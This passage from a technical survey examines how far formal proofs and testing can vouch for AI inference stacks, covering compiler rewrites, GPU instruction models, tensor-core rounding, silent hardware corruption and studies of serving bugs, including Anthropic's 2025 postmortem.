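Such proofs could also make compilers faster. XLA's developers had restricted a rule about padding before a convolution, commenting that "we cowardly refuse to think about it" in the general case. Arora and colleagues found a general version of the rule and proved it correct.

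TensorRight's proofs leave out all 29 rules that depend on memory layout, including those that reshape a tensor, although layout is a known source of silent errors in PyTorch. The proofs cover the rules as written in TensorRight's own language, not the C++ code that XLA uses to apply them. They also treat floating-point tensor entries as real numbers.

Verified tensor languages allow more general proofs, but people have to write those proofs. *Axon* (2026) cites a framework by Liu and colleagues with Rocq proofs of tiling and fusion, and Arora and colleagues note that the framework also handles reshaping. *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* (2026) gives Lean proofs about einsum, a common notation for sums of products of tensors. These proofs hold for any semiring, a number system in which addition and multiplication obey the usual laws, but floating-point numbers are not a semiring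 because the order of additions can change the sum.

### Comparing the graph before and after

Equivalence checkers examine one model at a time. They are especially useful when engineers divide a model among several processors, because the effects of a mistake in that step can take a long time to show. *TTrace* (2025) describes a bug in distributed training that took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to produce a 3% difference in the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

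Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, compare the graph for one device with the graph for many. Suppose two devices share a matrix multiplication XW, with X split into left and right halves and W into top and bottom halves. Each device multiplies its own pair, and the checker has to confirm that

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂.

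The tool, Scalify, puts both graphs into an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It then applies rewrite rules and merges groups. If the two outputs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. Otherwise, Scalify reports where in the source code they diverge.

One bug they describe, in Amazon's software for its AI chips, mixed up tokens from different prompts. Suppose prompts a and b have three tokens each, stored as a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3. The faulty code divided this list into two rows of three, giving a1, b1, a2 and b2, a3, b3. It should have made three rows of two and then swapped rows and columns, giving a1, a2, a3 and b1, b2, b3. Both results have the same shape, so the mistake didn't cause a crash.

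Scalify found five new bugs in Amazon's software and 17 of 19 known ones. It checked Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, within minutes. Zulkifli and colleagues report that TrainVerify, an earlier tool based on an SMT solver, can take days on very large models.

The result still depends on the rewrite rules and the single-device graph being correct, and Scalify ignores rounding by design. Emerge, which Zhan and colleagues used to compare vLLM with Transformers, gets its graphs from TorchDynamo, so the comparison would omit any operation that TorchDynamo failed to record.

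### A rewrite that holds only for real numbers

The outputs of softmax add up to 1, so a compiler could replace sum(softmax(x)) with 1 and skip the calculation. Feng and colleagues found that TorchInductor does this.

Suppose x has three equal entries and the machine keeps three decimal digits. Each entry's share of the total is 0.333, and the shares sum to 0.999. If the program then rounds down to a whole number, eager mode returns 0 and the compiled program returns 1. Binary floating point keeps more digits, but its sums can also fall just below 1.

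PyTorch's developers confirmed this as a bug, although the compiled program gave the exact answer, 1. In practice, then, "correct" for torch.compile means close to eager mode, including eager mode's rounding errors.

### From the same meaning to a stated error

Under CompCert's theorem, a compiled program may do only what its source allows. If the source allows only the exact bits that eager mode produces, a compiler that reorders a sum will usually violate the theorem. Someone could prove an AI compiler correct in CompCert's sense, but it would have to give up many of the optimisations that make it worth using. Its users accept small changes in return for speed, so the theorem would need a tolerance. For a source program p, a compiled program t and every allowed input x, it might require

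|t(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε.

Feng and colleagues use a similar criterion in testing, counting a difference as a bug only if it exceeds both 0.001 in absolute terms and 1% in relative terms. A test checks this on a few inputs, but a theorem would have to cover every possible input.

Tolerances don't combine as simply as CompCert's proofs of separate passes. If one pass changes a result from 1.000 to 1.009 and the next changes it to 1.018, each change is within a tolerance of 0.01, but the total change of 0.018 is not. An e-graph has the same problem if it treats results within a tolerance as equal, because it relies on the rule that two expressions equal to a third are equal to each other.

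Later operations can also magnify a small error. For example, 0.002 and 0.003 differ by only 0.001, but their reciprocals are 500 and about 333. In one of Feng's bugs, TorchInductor miscalculated a value close to zero, and the error became visible only after a division. Rounding down, or choosing the token with the highest logit, can turn even a tiny difference into a different answer.

It would be better to measure the error from the exact result. Write p* for the function that the source program would compute without rounding. If every pass preserves p*, the passes chain perfectly, because they preserve an equality. Rounding then has to be bounded only once, for the final program:

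|t(x) − p*(x)| ≤ δ.

Proofs like TensorRight's could supply the first part. The second part would catch errors that don't appear in exact arithmetic, such as one bug in Li's sample, which converted an intermediate result to 16 bits. But it needs a useful value of δ for an entire model, as a correctness proof for an inference engine would. This definition would also accept the softmax rewrite that PyTorch's developers consider a bug, unless the specification separately required agreement with eager mode.

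### Reaching the vendor's machine code

Translation validation could remove ptxas from the trusted base without access to its source code. A validator would prove, for each GPU kernel, that the PTX and the SASS compute the same thing. seL4's developers did the equivalent for C and Arm machine code, but they had a formal model of Arm's instructions. Nvidia publishes a specification of PTX but no information about SASS, according to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025). *CuAsmRL* (2025) describes SASS as "only vaguely documented". SASS also changes from one GPU generation to the next.

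Researchers have reconstructed much of it. *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) translates SASS into LLVM's intermediate language, which many analysis tools can read. It produced valid LLVM code for all 11,977 GPU kernels the researchers tried. They ran the ones they could test on an ordinary processor, and more than 90% in each collection gave the right output.

A validator needs the exact meaning of every instruction, but SASS leaves much of what a program does implicit. It keeps integers, floating-point numbers and memory addresses in the same registers, without labels, so one instruction may read a register as a floating-point number and the next may read it as an integer. Some instructions also use registers they don't name. For example, one matrix instruction on Nvidia's Hopper chips lists four operands but uses 164 registers.

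The validator would also need a precise model of the arithmetic. *SFU-Sim* (2026) provides a bit-exact model of the Nvidia unit that calculates functions such as reciprocals and square roots. For such a function, ptxas may translate a single PTX instruction into one SASS instruction or into a sequence that also scales the input and corrects the result, so the validator would have to compare whole sequences. It would also need rules for when one thread's writes become visible to another, because ptxas can rearrange memory accesses and synchronisation.

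Nvidia distributes some GPU kernels, including those in its matrix multiplication library cuBLAS, as machine code without the source. A validator has no source to compare with that code, so it would need a separate specification of what each kernel should compute.

Finally, the validated code must be the code that runs. If a program doesn't include SASS for the GPU in use, Nvidia's driver compiles the PTX again on the user's machine. A validated system would have to ship SASS for that exact type of GPU and run nothing else.

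## What must be assumed about the hardware?

Even a proof about the final machine code would rest on a description of the chip. To apply the proof to a real server, someone has to assume four things:

- The instruction-set model gives each instruction its true meaning.
- The arithmetic circuits compute the right function.
- Every manufactured chip works as designed, every time.
- Nothing else alters the data, such as a disturbance in memory or a faulty driver.

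Engineers with access to a chip's design can prove that its circuits implement the instruction set and its arithmetic, but no proof can show that a physical chip is free of defects.

### Is the instruction-set model right?

Ordinary processors are in the best position. According to Heiser's *seL4*, Arm and RISC-V both have formal specifications, and seL4's binary verification connects to them, but nothing guarantees that a given processor implements its specification correctly. Lööw and colleagues could prove that Silver does because they had designed it. Makers of commercial processors could attempt the same proof, but outsiders would need the designs. A specification can also be wrong, as the bug in RISC-V's Sail model showed.

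Nvidia describes PTX in prose, so researchers have to write the formal definitions themselves. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) does this in 2,629 lines. Its definitions first let a thread read any value from memory, then discard every run that breaks PTX's rules about memory. Suppose location x holds 0, thread 0 writes 1 to it, both threads pass a barrier, and thread 1 reads x. At first, thread 1 may read 0, 1, 57 or anything else. But the barrier puts the write before the read, so only the runs in which thread 1 reads 1 remain. Without the barrier, the rules would not guarantee that result.

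This method can handle data-dependent branches, which Volta can't, and the asynchronous instructions that LARK rejects. Koska and colleagues used it to verify nine short programs with 454 instructions in total, including a simple FlashAttention and a mixture-of-experts layer made up of three GPU kernels. The proofs total 34,034 lines. They treat all numbers as exact, and they cover handwritten PTX, which is easier to reason about than a compiler's output.

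Where Nvidia's documentation is ambiguous, Koska and colleagues chose the reading that permits more outcomes. As with the hardware model beneath xv6, permitting too much is safer than permitting too little. They also constructed a valid run for every permitted launch, to rule out an empty guarantee like the one in CakeML's compiler theorem.

Reading the documentation cautiously doesn't help if the documentation is wrong or the chip doesn't follow it. Koska and colleagues assume that ptxas and the hardware implement PTX correctly, and that the program never does anything PTX leaves undefined.

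Zhang and colleagues tested LARK's definitions against real chips. For each operation, a test program compares the GPU's result with the Lean definition's on the same inputs, which include random values and special cases such as zero and powers of two. Any difference counts as a failure unless it comes from a declared simplification, such as exact arithmetic. The tests caught a mistake in the Lean definition of an exponential instruction. The definition used eˣ, but the hardware approximates 2ˣ, so for x = 3 the definition gave about 20 instead of 8.

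An instruction with one 32-bit input has about 4 billion possible input values, so a GPU could try them all. Three such inputs have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible combinations, so tests can cover only a tiny sample. Tests of memory ordering are even weaker, because they reveal only the orders that happen to occur.

Researchers are still working out how instructions are encoded in SASS, the machine code below PTX. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F₂ Linear Algebra*, notes that Nvidia supplies a tool that turns machine code into readable text, but no public tool that does the reverse for recent data-centre GPUs. Gai inferred the reverse mapping from 3,225 compiled files and used it to rebuild all 3.4 billion bytes of their machine code exactly. Nvidia's tool sometimes omitted a bit from the text, so two different instructions produced the same text.

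*Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) recovered 975 instruction forms for one Blackwell GPU target and checked them against Nvidia's tool. Both projects show how to encode an instruction, but neither defines what the instruction does. A complete formal model would require Nvidia to publish what each instruction does, or researchers to infer it by experiment for each generation of chips.

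### Do the arithmetic units compute the right function?

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The divider used a lookup table to choose each digit of the answer, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. On a faulty chip,

4,195,835 − (4,195,835 / 3,145,727) × 3,145,727

came out as 256 instead of 0. Intel estimated that the bug affected about one in nine billion random divisions, which explains why ordinary testing missed it. Replacing the chips cost the company $475 million.

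Intel and AMD then turned to formal proof. J Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved the division algorithm of AMD's K5 processor correct, and David Russinoff did the same for multiplication, division and square root on the Athlon. At Intel, John Harrison verified floating-point algorithms for the Itanium, and the company later made formal verification the main check on the execution units of its Core i7.

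The specification for these proofs fits on one line, because the IEEE 754 standard requires division to return the exact quotient, correctly rounded. The matrix units that do most of a language model's arithmetic have no such standard. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) found that Nvidia's tensor cores follow IEEE 754 in double precision but not in the lower-precision formats that AI uses. Rounding after every addition would need more circuitry, and AI models usually tolerate small errors.

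In these formats, a tensor core adds several products at once. It aligns them with the largest, drops any digits beyond a fixed width, and adds what remains. The table gives Khattak and Mikaitis's findings for 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit output. The last two columns apply them to two sums whose exact value is 1 + 2⁻²³.

| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ | 1 + four terms of 2⁻²⁵ |
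|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ |

Adding from left to right in ordinary single precision gives 1 for both sums, so the newer chips are more accurate here. But their results differ from the older chips', so a bit-exact proof for one generation may not hold for the next.

The differences can be much larger with 8-bit inputs. The H100's native 8-bit matrix instruction produces a 32-bit result but keeps only 13 binary places while adding. Suppose one product is 1 and 31 others are each 2⁻¹⁴. The exact sum is about 1.0019, but the H100 drops all the small products and returns 1. The standard rounding bound for a float32 sum of this length allows an error of about 0.000002, roughly a thousandth of the actual error. The B200 keeps 25 places and returns the right answer. The H100 also returns the right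 answer if the program uses a different PTX instruction, which first converts the inputs to 16 bits.

On the V100, a sum of products can depend on which factors were multiplied, even when the products are the same. Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25, 2⁻²³ and 2⁻²³, and got the exact sum, 2.25 + 2⁻²², when 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 when it came from 1 × 2.25. A specification that multiplied the pairs and then applied one fixed rule to the products would therefore be wrong.

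To build their software models of these units, Khattak and Mikaitis first ran inputs designed to expose particular features. They then compared each model with a GPU on up to 10 million random inputs and corrected the model until no differences remained. This agreement is good evidence that the models are correct, but it isn't proof, because 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers allow about 10⁷⁷ inputs. A user later reported a mismatch that revealed an unexpected rule for extremely small numbers.

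*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the software to AMD's chips and warns that many simulations still assume IEEE arithmetic. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* expresses three generations of Nvidia's tensor cores as logical formulas, so a solver can check properties for every input instead of a sample. The paper compares two methods of imitating single-precision multiplication with 16-bit tensor cores and finds that the newer one, designed to be more accurate, is less accurate for some inputs. These conclusions hold for the real chips only if the formulas match the circuits, and the formulas conflict in subtle ways with some earlier tests.

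Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing a bit-exact specification for each unit and proving that the circuit meets it, as Intel and AMD did for division. Even the specification alone would let researchers prove rounding bounds, with the circuit's correctness as a single, explicit assumption.

### Does every chip work every time?

A chip can be faulty even if its design is correct. Faulty hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large measurement, which covers 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's training jobs. There were 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

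*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites two older figures for silent corruption during training. Meta attributed six interruptions to it over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six were 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

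All three figures are probably too low. Meta counted only corruption that stopped the job, but 15 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused no visible failure. The figures also measure incidents rather than wrong calculations. One faulty chip can corrupt many results before anyone removes it, so the figures do not give the probability that a particular chatbot answer is wrong.

Testing chips before use catches only some faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance.

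The faults also depended on the data. One GPU multiplied 32-bit matrices incorrectly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had first triggered an alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. On two GPUs, adding code to record intermediate results made the errors less frequent, probably because it changed the timing.

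The faults can be extremely local. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit, whose ordinary arithmetic circuits gave correct results on the same inputs. The vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed strict screening, so the tests may do better on chips that have not been screened.

Redundant calculation can catch hardware errors during normal operation. For a matrix product C = AB, the row sums of C should equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first row of C is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a faulty chip returned 26 instead of 22, the row would add up to 45, which doesn't match the expected 41. For large matrices, this check takes far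 less computation than repeating the multiplication.

Rounding can make the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Lei and colleagues therefore calculate them from the 32-bit running totals, before the result is rounded to 16 bits. If the sums differ suspiciously, the system repeats the calculation and compares the results bit by bit. It checks only a sample of the matrix products, and the whole system slowed training by 0.86%. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the network it did not monitor.

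Comparing bits can reveal faulty hardware only if healthy chips always return the same result. Fixing the order of operations to make an inference engine deterministic therefore also helps find faulty chips. Zheng and colleagues report that making training deterministic changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) saves work by repeating only the calculation of attention's queries and keys (the numbers attention compares between tokens) and using checks that need less computation elsewhere. Errors deliberately introduced into the query and key calculation barely changed the training loss at first but did the most lasting damage. The combined checks slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on two models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer.

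Xia and colleagues assume that a fault is temporary and will not affect both calculations in the same way. But every incident Lei and colleagues detected came from a lasting defect in a particular chip, even though the errors appeared only now and then. A chip that fails every time could give the same wrong answer twice, so it is safer to run the second calculation on a different chip.

Access to chip designs would make these checks easier to evaluate. Most studies inject errors of an assumed form, such as random bit flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* instead simulated faults in individual gates of a production-class GPU design to show what kinds of errors real defects could cause. Outsiders cannot repeat this for a commercial GPU without its gate-level design.

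### What else can change the data?

Data can also change while it sits in memory. Radiation can flip a bit, and so can Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that it disturbs neighbouring rows. Heiser writes that seL4's guarantees no longer apply if someone can make the hardware malfunction in this way. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated Rowhammer on an Nvidia graphics card, and Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction.

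The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. Suppose a model stores the weight 0.5 in bfloat16. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to about 0.504, which would rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, making it about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data. A typical scheme corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two, but may miss larger errors. Engineers can prove that the error-correcting code has these properties, but not that the circuits applying it always work. Lei and colleagues found a faulty GPU in which a single bit flipped in memory without triggering error correction. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source of the corruption they studied and found no link between that corruption and the number of reported memory errors. Error correction protects data only once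 it is stored, so it would not detect that an arithmetic unit had calculated 6 × 7 as 43.

Software can add some protection. A model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so a server can periodically check them against a known checksum. This doesn't work for the KV cache, which changes with every token.

Drivers and firmware can alter the same memory. A GPU's driver usually runs inside the operating-system kernel with full hardware privilege, and it controls which parts of the GPU's memory each program can use. Firmware, the built-in software that runs on small processors inside the GPU, also helps manage the device. An error in either could overwrite the weights or start the wrong GPU kernel, even if every proof about the engine and the GPU kernels was valid.

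One option is to isolate the driver. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 that can run an ordinary Linux driver inside its own virtual machine. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can access, stops the driver's device from overwriting the rest of the system. If the IOMMU works, this protects seL4 and other programs. It doesn't protect the AI model's answers, because the driver still has to load the weights and start the GPU kernels, and it could do either incorrectly.

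Removing the driver from the trusted base would therefore require a proof about the driver itself. Heiser reports that early experiments with automated tools suggest this is feasible for small components. A LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. GPU drivers are far larger and do much more. Nvidia published the source code of the privileged part of its Linux driver in 2022, so outsiders could try to verify that part, but its GPU firmware remains closed-source. Attestation can identify the firmware a machine has loaded, but someone would still have to show that the firmware is correct.

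## Which layers most often hide errors?

In verified systems, almost all the known errors are in specifications, verification tools or the unproved code around the proved part. In AI serving, developers have traced wrong answers to every layer from request routing down to the chips, and no single layer dominates. Most of the evidence is bug counts, which researchers collected in such different ways that figures from separate studies often can't be compared.

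### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and its proof mainly concerns the protocol that keeps the copies consistent. The researchers read the code and tested it under conditions such as duplicate network packets and interrupted disk writes.

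"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Three were in verification tools and two in specifications.

Many of the shim-layer bugs were ordinary mistakes about what the operating system guarantees. Verdi's shim treated each network read as a whole request, so it crashed when only part had arrived. It also deleted its old data snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. One crash happened in code generated from the proved part, where a recursive function ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

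The most serious tool failure combined two mistakes. IronFleet's package included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The verifier then printed one message reporting no errors, then another reporting the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the first message and treated the program as verified. In this state it would accept any program, even one containing a false assertion.

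One bug was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the server to ignore repeated requests. The server did ignore them, so if the network delivered "add 1" twice, a counter went up only once. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this check, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not cover repeated requests. An application that relied on the usual definition could still go wrong.

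The researchers also built a tool that disables pieces of code at random and checks whether the program still verifies. On three of IronFleet's functions, it averaged 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the check for repeated requests and still passed. Such tests can reveal that a specification requires too little, but they take many attempts unless a developer guides them.

In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the verified systems. Users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. In a mailing-list reply titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) argued that the fair comparison is with systems checked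 by other techniques for the same cost.

We should also expect fewer errors in proved code. A single mistake is enough to make unproved code wrong, but a wrong program can pass verification only if the specification or the verifier also has a mistake that happens to hide the program's.

### Eleven gaps in a finished proof

SP1 Hypercube is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the run was correct. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct Labs, and the security company Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify SP1's handling of 62 RISC-V instructions against the official Sail model. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of these instructions. The table lists the other 11.

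| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| SLTI (a comparison) | The assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem proves nothing |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU (loads of two or four bytes) | The specification describes loading one byte, and the proof is unfinished |
| LB, LBU (loads of one byte) | The proof is unfinished |
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | There is no theorem |
| JALR (a jump) | An extra assumption excludes some valid inputs |

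A line in the SLTI theorem, copied from a neighbouring proof, required a certain value to be 0, while another assumption required it to be 1. CakeML's compiler theorem had a similarly unsatisfiable assumption. Once someone corrected the line, the intended SLTI theorem was easy to prove, so SP1 had handled the instruction correctly.

With JALR, the error was in SP1 itself. The instruction adds a constant to a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the result. If the sum is 1,001, the program should continue at address 1,000. SP1 did not clear the bit, so its check that the address was divisible by 4 failed. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, so it did not cover this input. The bug could stop SP1 from producing a proof for a valid program, but it did not allow a false proof. Succinct has since fixed it.

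RISC-V's standard test suite exposed the JALR bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, failing one because of this bug and the other on an instruction it had never implemented. Ordinary tests could not have revealed the flaws in the theorems, because tests run the program, not the proof. Alex Hicks, one of the reviewers, found those flaws by giving an AI agent the JALR bug as an example. The agent listed each theorem's goal and assumptions and compared them with the RISC-V specification.

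### Three faults at Anthropic

AI companies rarely publish detailed accounts of their serving errors. The main exception is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which explains how three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs.

| Fault | Period | Models | Share of requests |
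|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August, with the fix complete by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| TPU servers had a wrong setting | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Not given |
| A compiler error affected the choice of tokens | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not given |

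The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected few people until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to those servers, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing also tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some users received many bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

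The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic identified the cause on 2 September, reversed the change and added a test for unexpected characters.

The third fault, which had a longer history, came from mixed numerical precision. Claude computed next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but Google's XLA compiler could convert some of the operations to 32 bits. Two steps that should have identified the same most likely token could then produce different results. Suppose one step computes the highest probability as 0.3345 in 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step uses the bfloat16 value, about 0.3340, it discards the most likely token.

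In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a different error in approximate top-k, the faster, approximate method that Claude's TPU software used to find the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results, while the same code gave correct results on a CPU.

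The error also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic first saw it in Haiku 3.5, then recognised the same symptoms in users' reports about Opus 3. Its engineers never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, which was slightly slower.

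Anthropic's checks, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, missed all three faults. One reason, quoted by Willison (2025), is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so a few bad tokens may not change a benchmark score. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints prompted the investigation, but they described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

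Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, some of which now run continuously on the production servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism is fair for the third fault, which a test comparing approximate top-k with an exact sort could have caught if it had used the affected batch sizes on a TPU. But no test of a single component would have revealed that requests were going to the wrong servers.

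The faults did not involve the model's weights, so any theorem about Claude as an exact-arithmetic function would have stayed true throughout. A guarantee like Vosti's would not have ruled out the first two, because it takes the engine's configuration as given.

Something similar happened one level higher in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a drop in quality to three changes in its products, while the inference layer worked normally. Two were deliberate: a lower default for how long Claude reasons, and an instruction to write shorter answers. The third was a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests,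 and users' reports again led Anthropic to the cause.

### Bugs in open-source engines

Public bug reports provide larger samples. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs that users had reported in five engines, including vLLM, by December 2024. About 65% were crashes, 13% produced unexpected output and only 1% were "silent errors".

That last figure is much lower than the 23% to 41% of bugs that were silent in the compiler studies, partly because the definitions differ. The compiler studies counted every wrong result without an error message as silent, while Liu and colleagues used the term mainly for corrupted model files and faulty code that had not yet caused a visible problem. Adding the unexpected outputs in their study gives about 14%, which is a fairer comparison.

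Causes are just as hard to compare. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of vLLM and Transformers in which about 40% of bugs came from misusing a programming interface. Liu and colleagues put only about 7% in that category, although their sample also included vLLM. The difference is so large probably because the researchers defined the categories differently and examined different bugs.

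Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, studied only errors that make answers worse without producing an error message. They searched vLLM's and SGLang's bug reports for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", then classified 70 resolved cases.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Engine code | 30.6% |
| Model definition or settings | 25.5% |
| GPU kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision, with no mistake in the logic | 19.4% |

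The silent errors in the sample come from all over the stack, but the sample cannot show how common they are, because the researchers selected for them. In one vLLM bug, Gemma 3's score on a standard benchmark fell by almost 30%. The model still wrote fluent answers, but it priced a $29 food order at $100. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that the code misused Gemma's sliding-window attention.

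In about half the cases, developers found the cause by comparing the engine with another implementation. Ekka automates this and has to distinguish bugs from rounding. For each component, it calculates

error ratio = (engine's distance from the 32-bit reference) / (16-bit reference's distance from the 32-bit reference).

Suppose rounding alone changes the reference's output by 0.010. If the engine's output differs from the reference's by 0.012, the ratio of the two differences is 1.2 and the cause is probably rounding. If it differs by 0.5, the ratio is 50 and there is probably a bug. Ekka looks for the first component where the ratio rises and stays high. It identified the cause correctly on the first attempt in 80% of benchmark cases, and it diagnosed four new errors, all of which developers confirmed.

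Some errors appear only when an engine handles several users' requests at once, so tests that send one request at a time miss them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that sends overlapping requests and varies their timing. It found 15 possible vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, and developers have confirmed ten of them. In one, an answer contained a value from another user's request. In another, a single valid request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for a first token, then stopped their requests completely.

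Different companies serving the same open-weight model may also get different results without any bug. Fireworks AI, which sells such a service, compared two ways of adding partial results from eight GPUs, one that uses the same order for every number and one that changes the order between chunks. The text looks normal either way, and the difference shows up only in a token-by-token comparison of probabilities. If two providers' answers differ, the cause could be rounding, lower-precision weights or a real error, and readers may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

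### Errors layer by layer

The table combines these results with evidence from the other layers. "Ordinary tests" means the checks developers usually run, such as unit tests and benchmarks.

| Layer | Evidence | Loud or silent? | Do ordinary tests find the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 of the 16 bugs found by Fonseca and colleagues; five empty or wrong SP1 theorems; a bug in RISC-V's Sail model | Silent | Rarely, because they don't examine the theorem |
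| Boundary between proved and unproved code | 11 of the same 16 bugs; SP1's jump instruction; CompCert's unproved front end | Mostly loud: 9 of the 11 caused a crash or hang | Yes, if they target the boundary: a purpose-built toolkit caught 10 of the 11 |
| Configuration and routing | Two of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 | Silent | Anthropic's did not |
| Engine and model definition | 929 bugs in five engines; 56% of causes in Ekka's sample | Mostly loud: about 65% of the 929 were crashes | Crashes, yes; wrong answers often require a second implementation or overlapping requests |
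| GPU kernels | 24.5% of causes in Ekka's sample; races in three of seven Nvidia tutorial programs | Often silent | Not reliably, because races depend on timing |
| Compilers | Silent errors were 23–41% of bugs in five samples; Anthropic's top-k fault | Both | Partly: five fuzzers together found 26 of 77 known silent bugs |
| Numerics | 19.4% of causes in Ekka's sample; vLLM's and SGLang's mismatches on Gemma | Silent | Only if they compare logits or probabilities |
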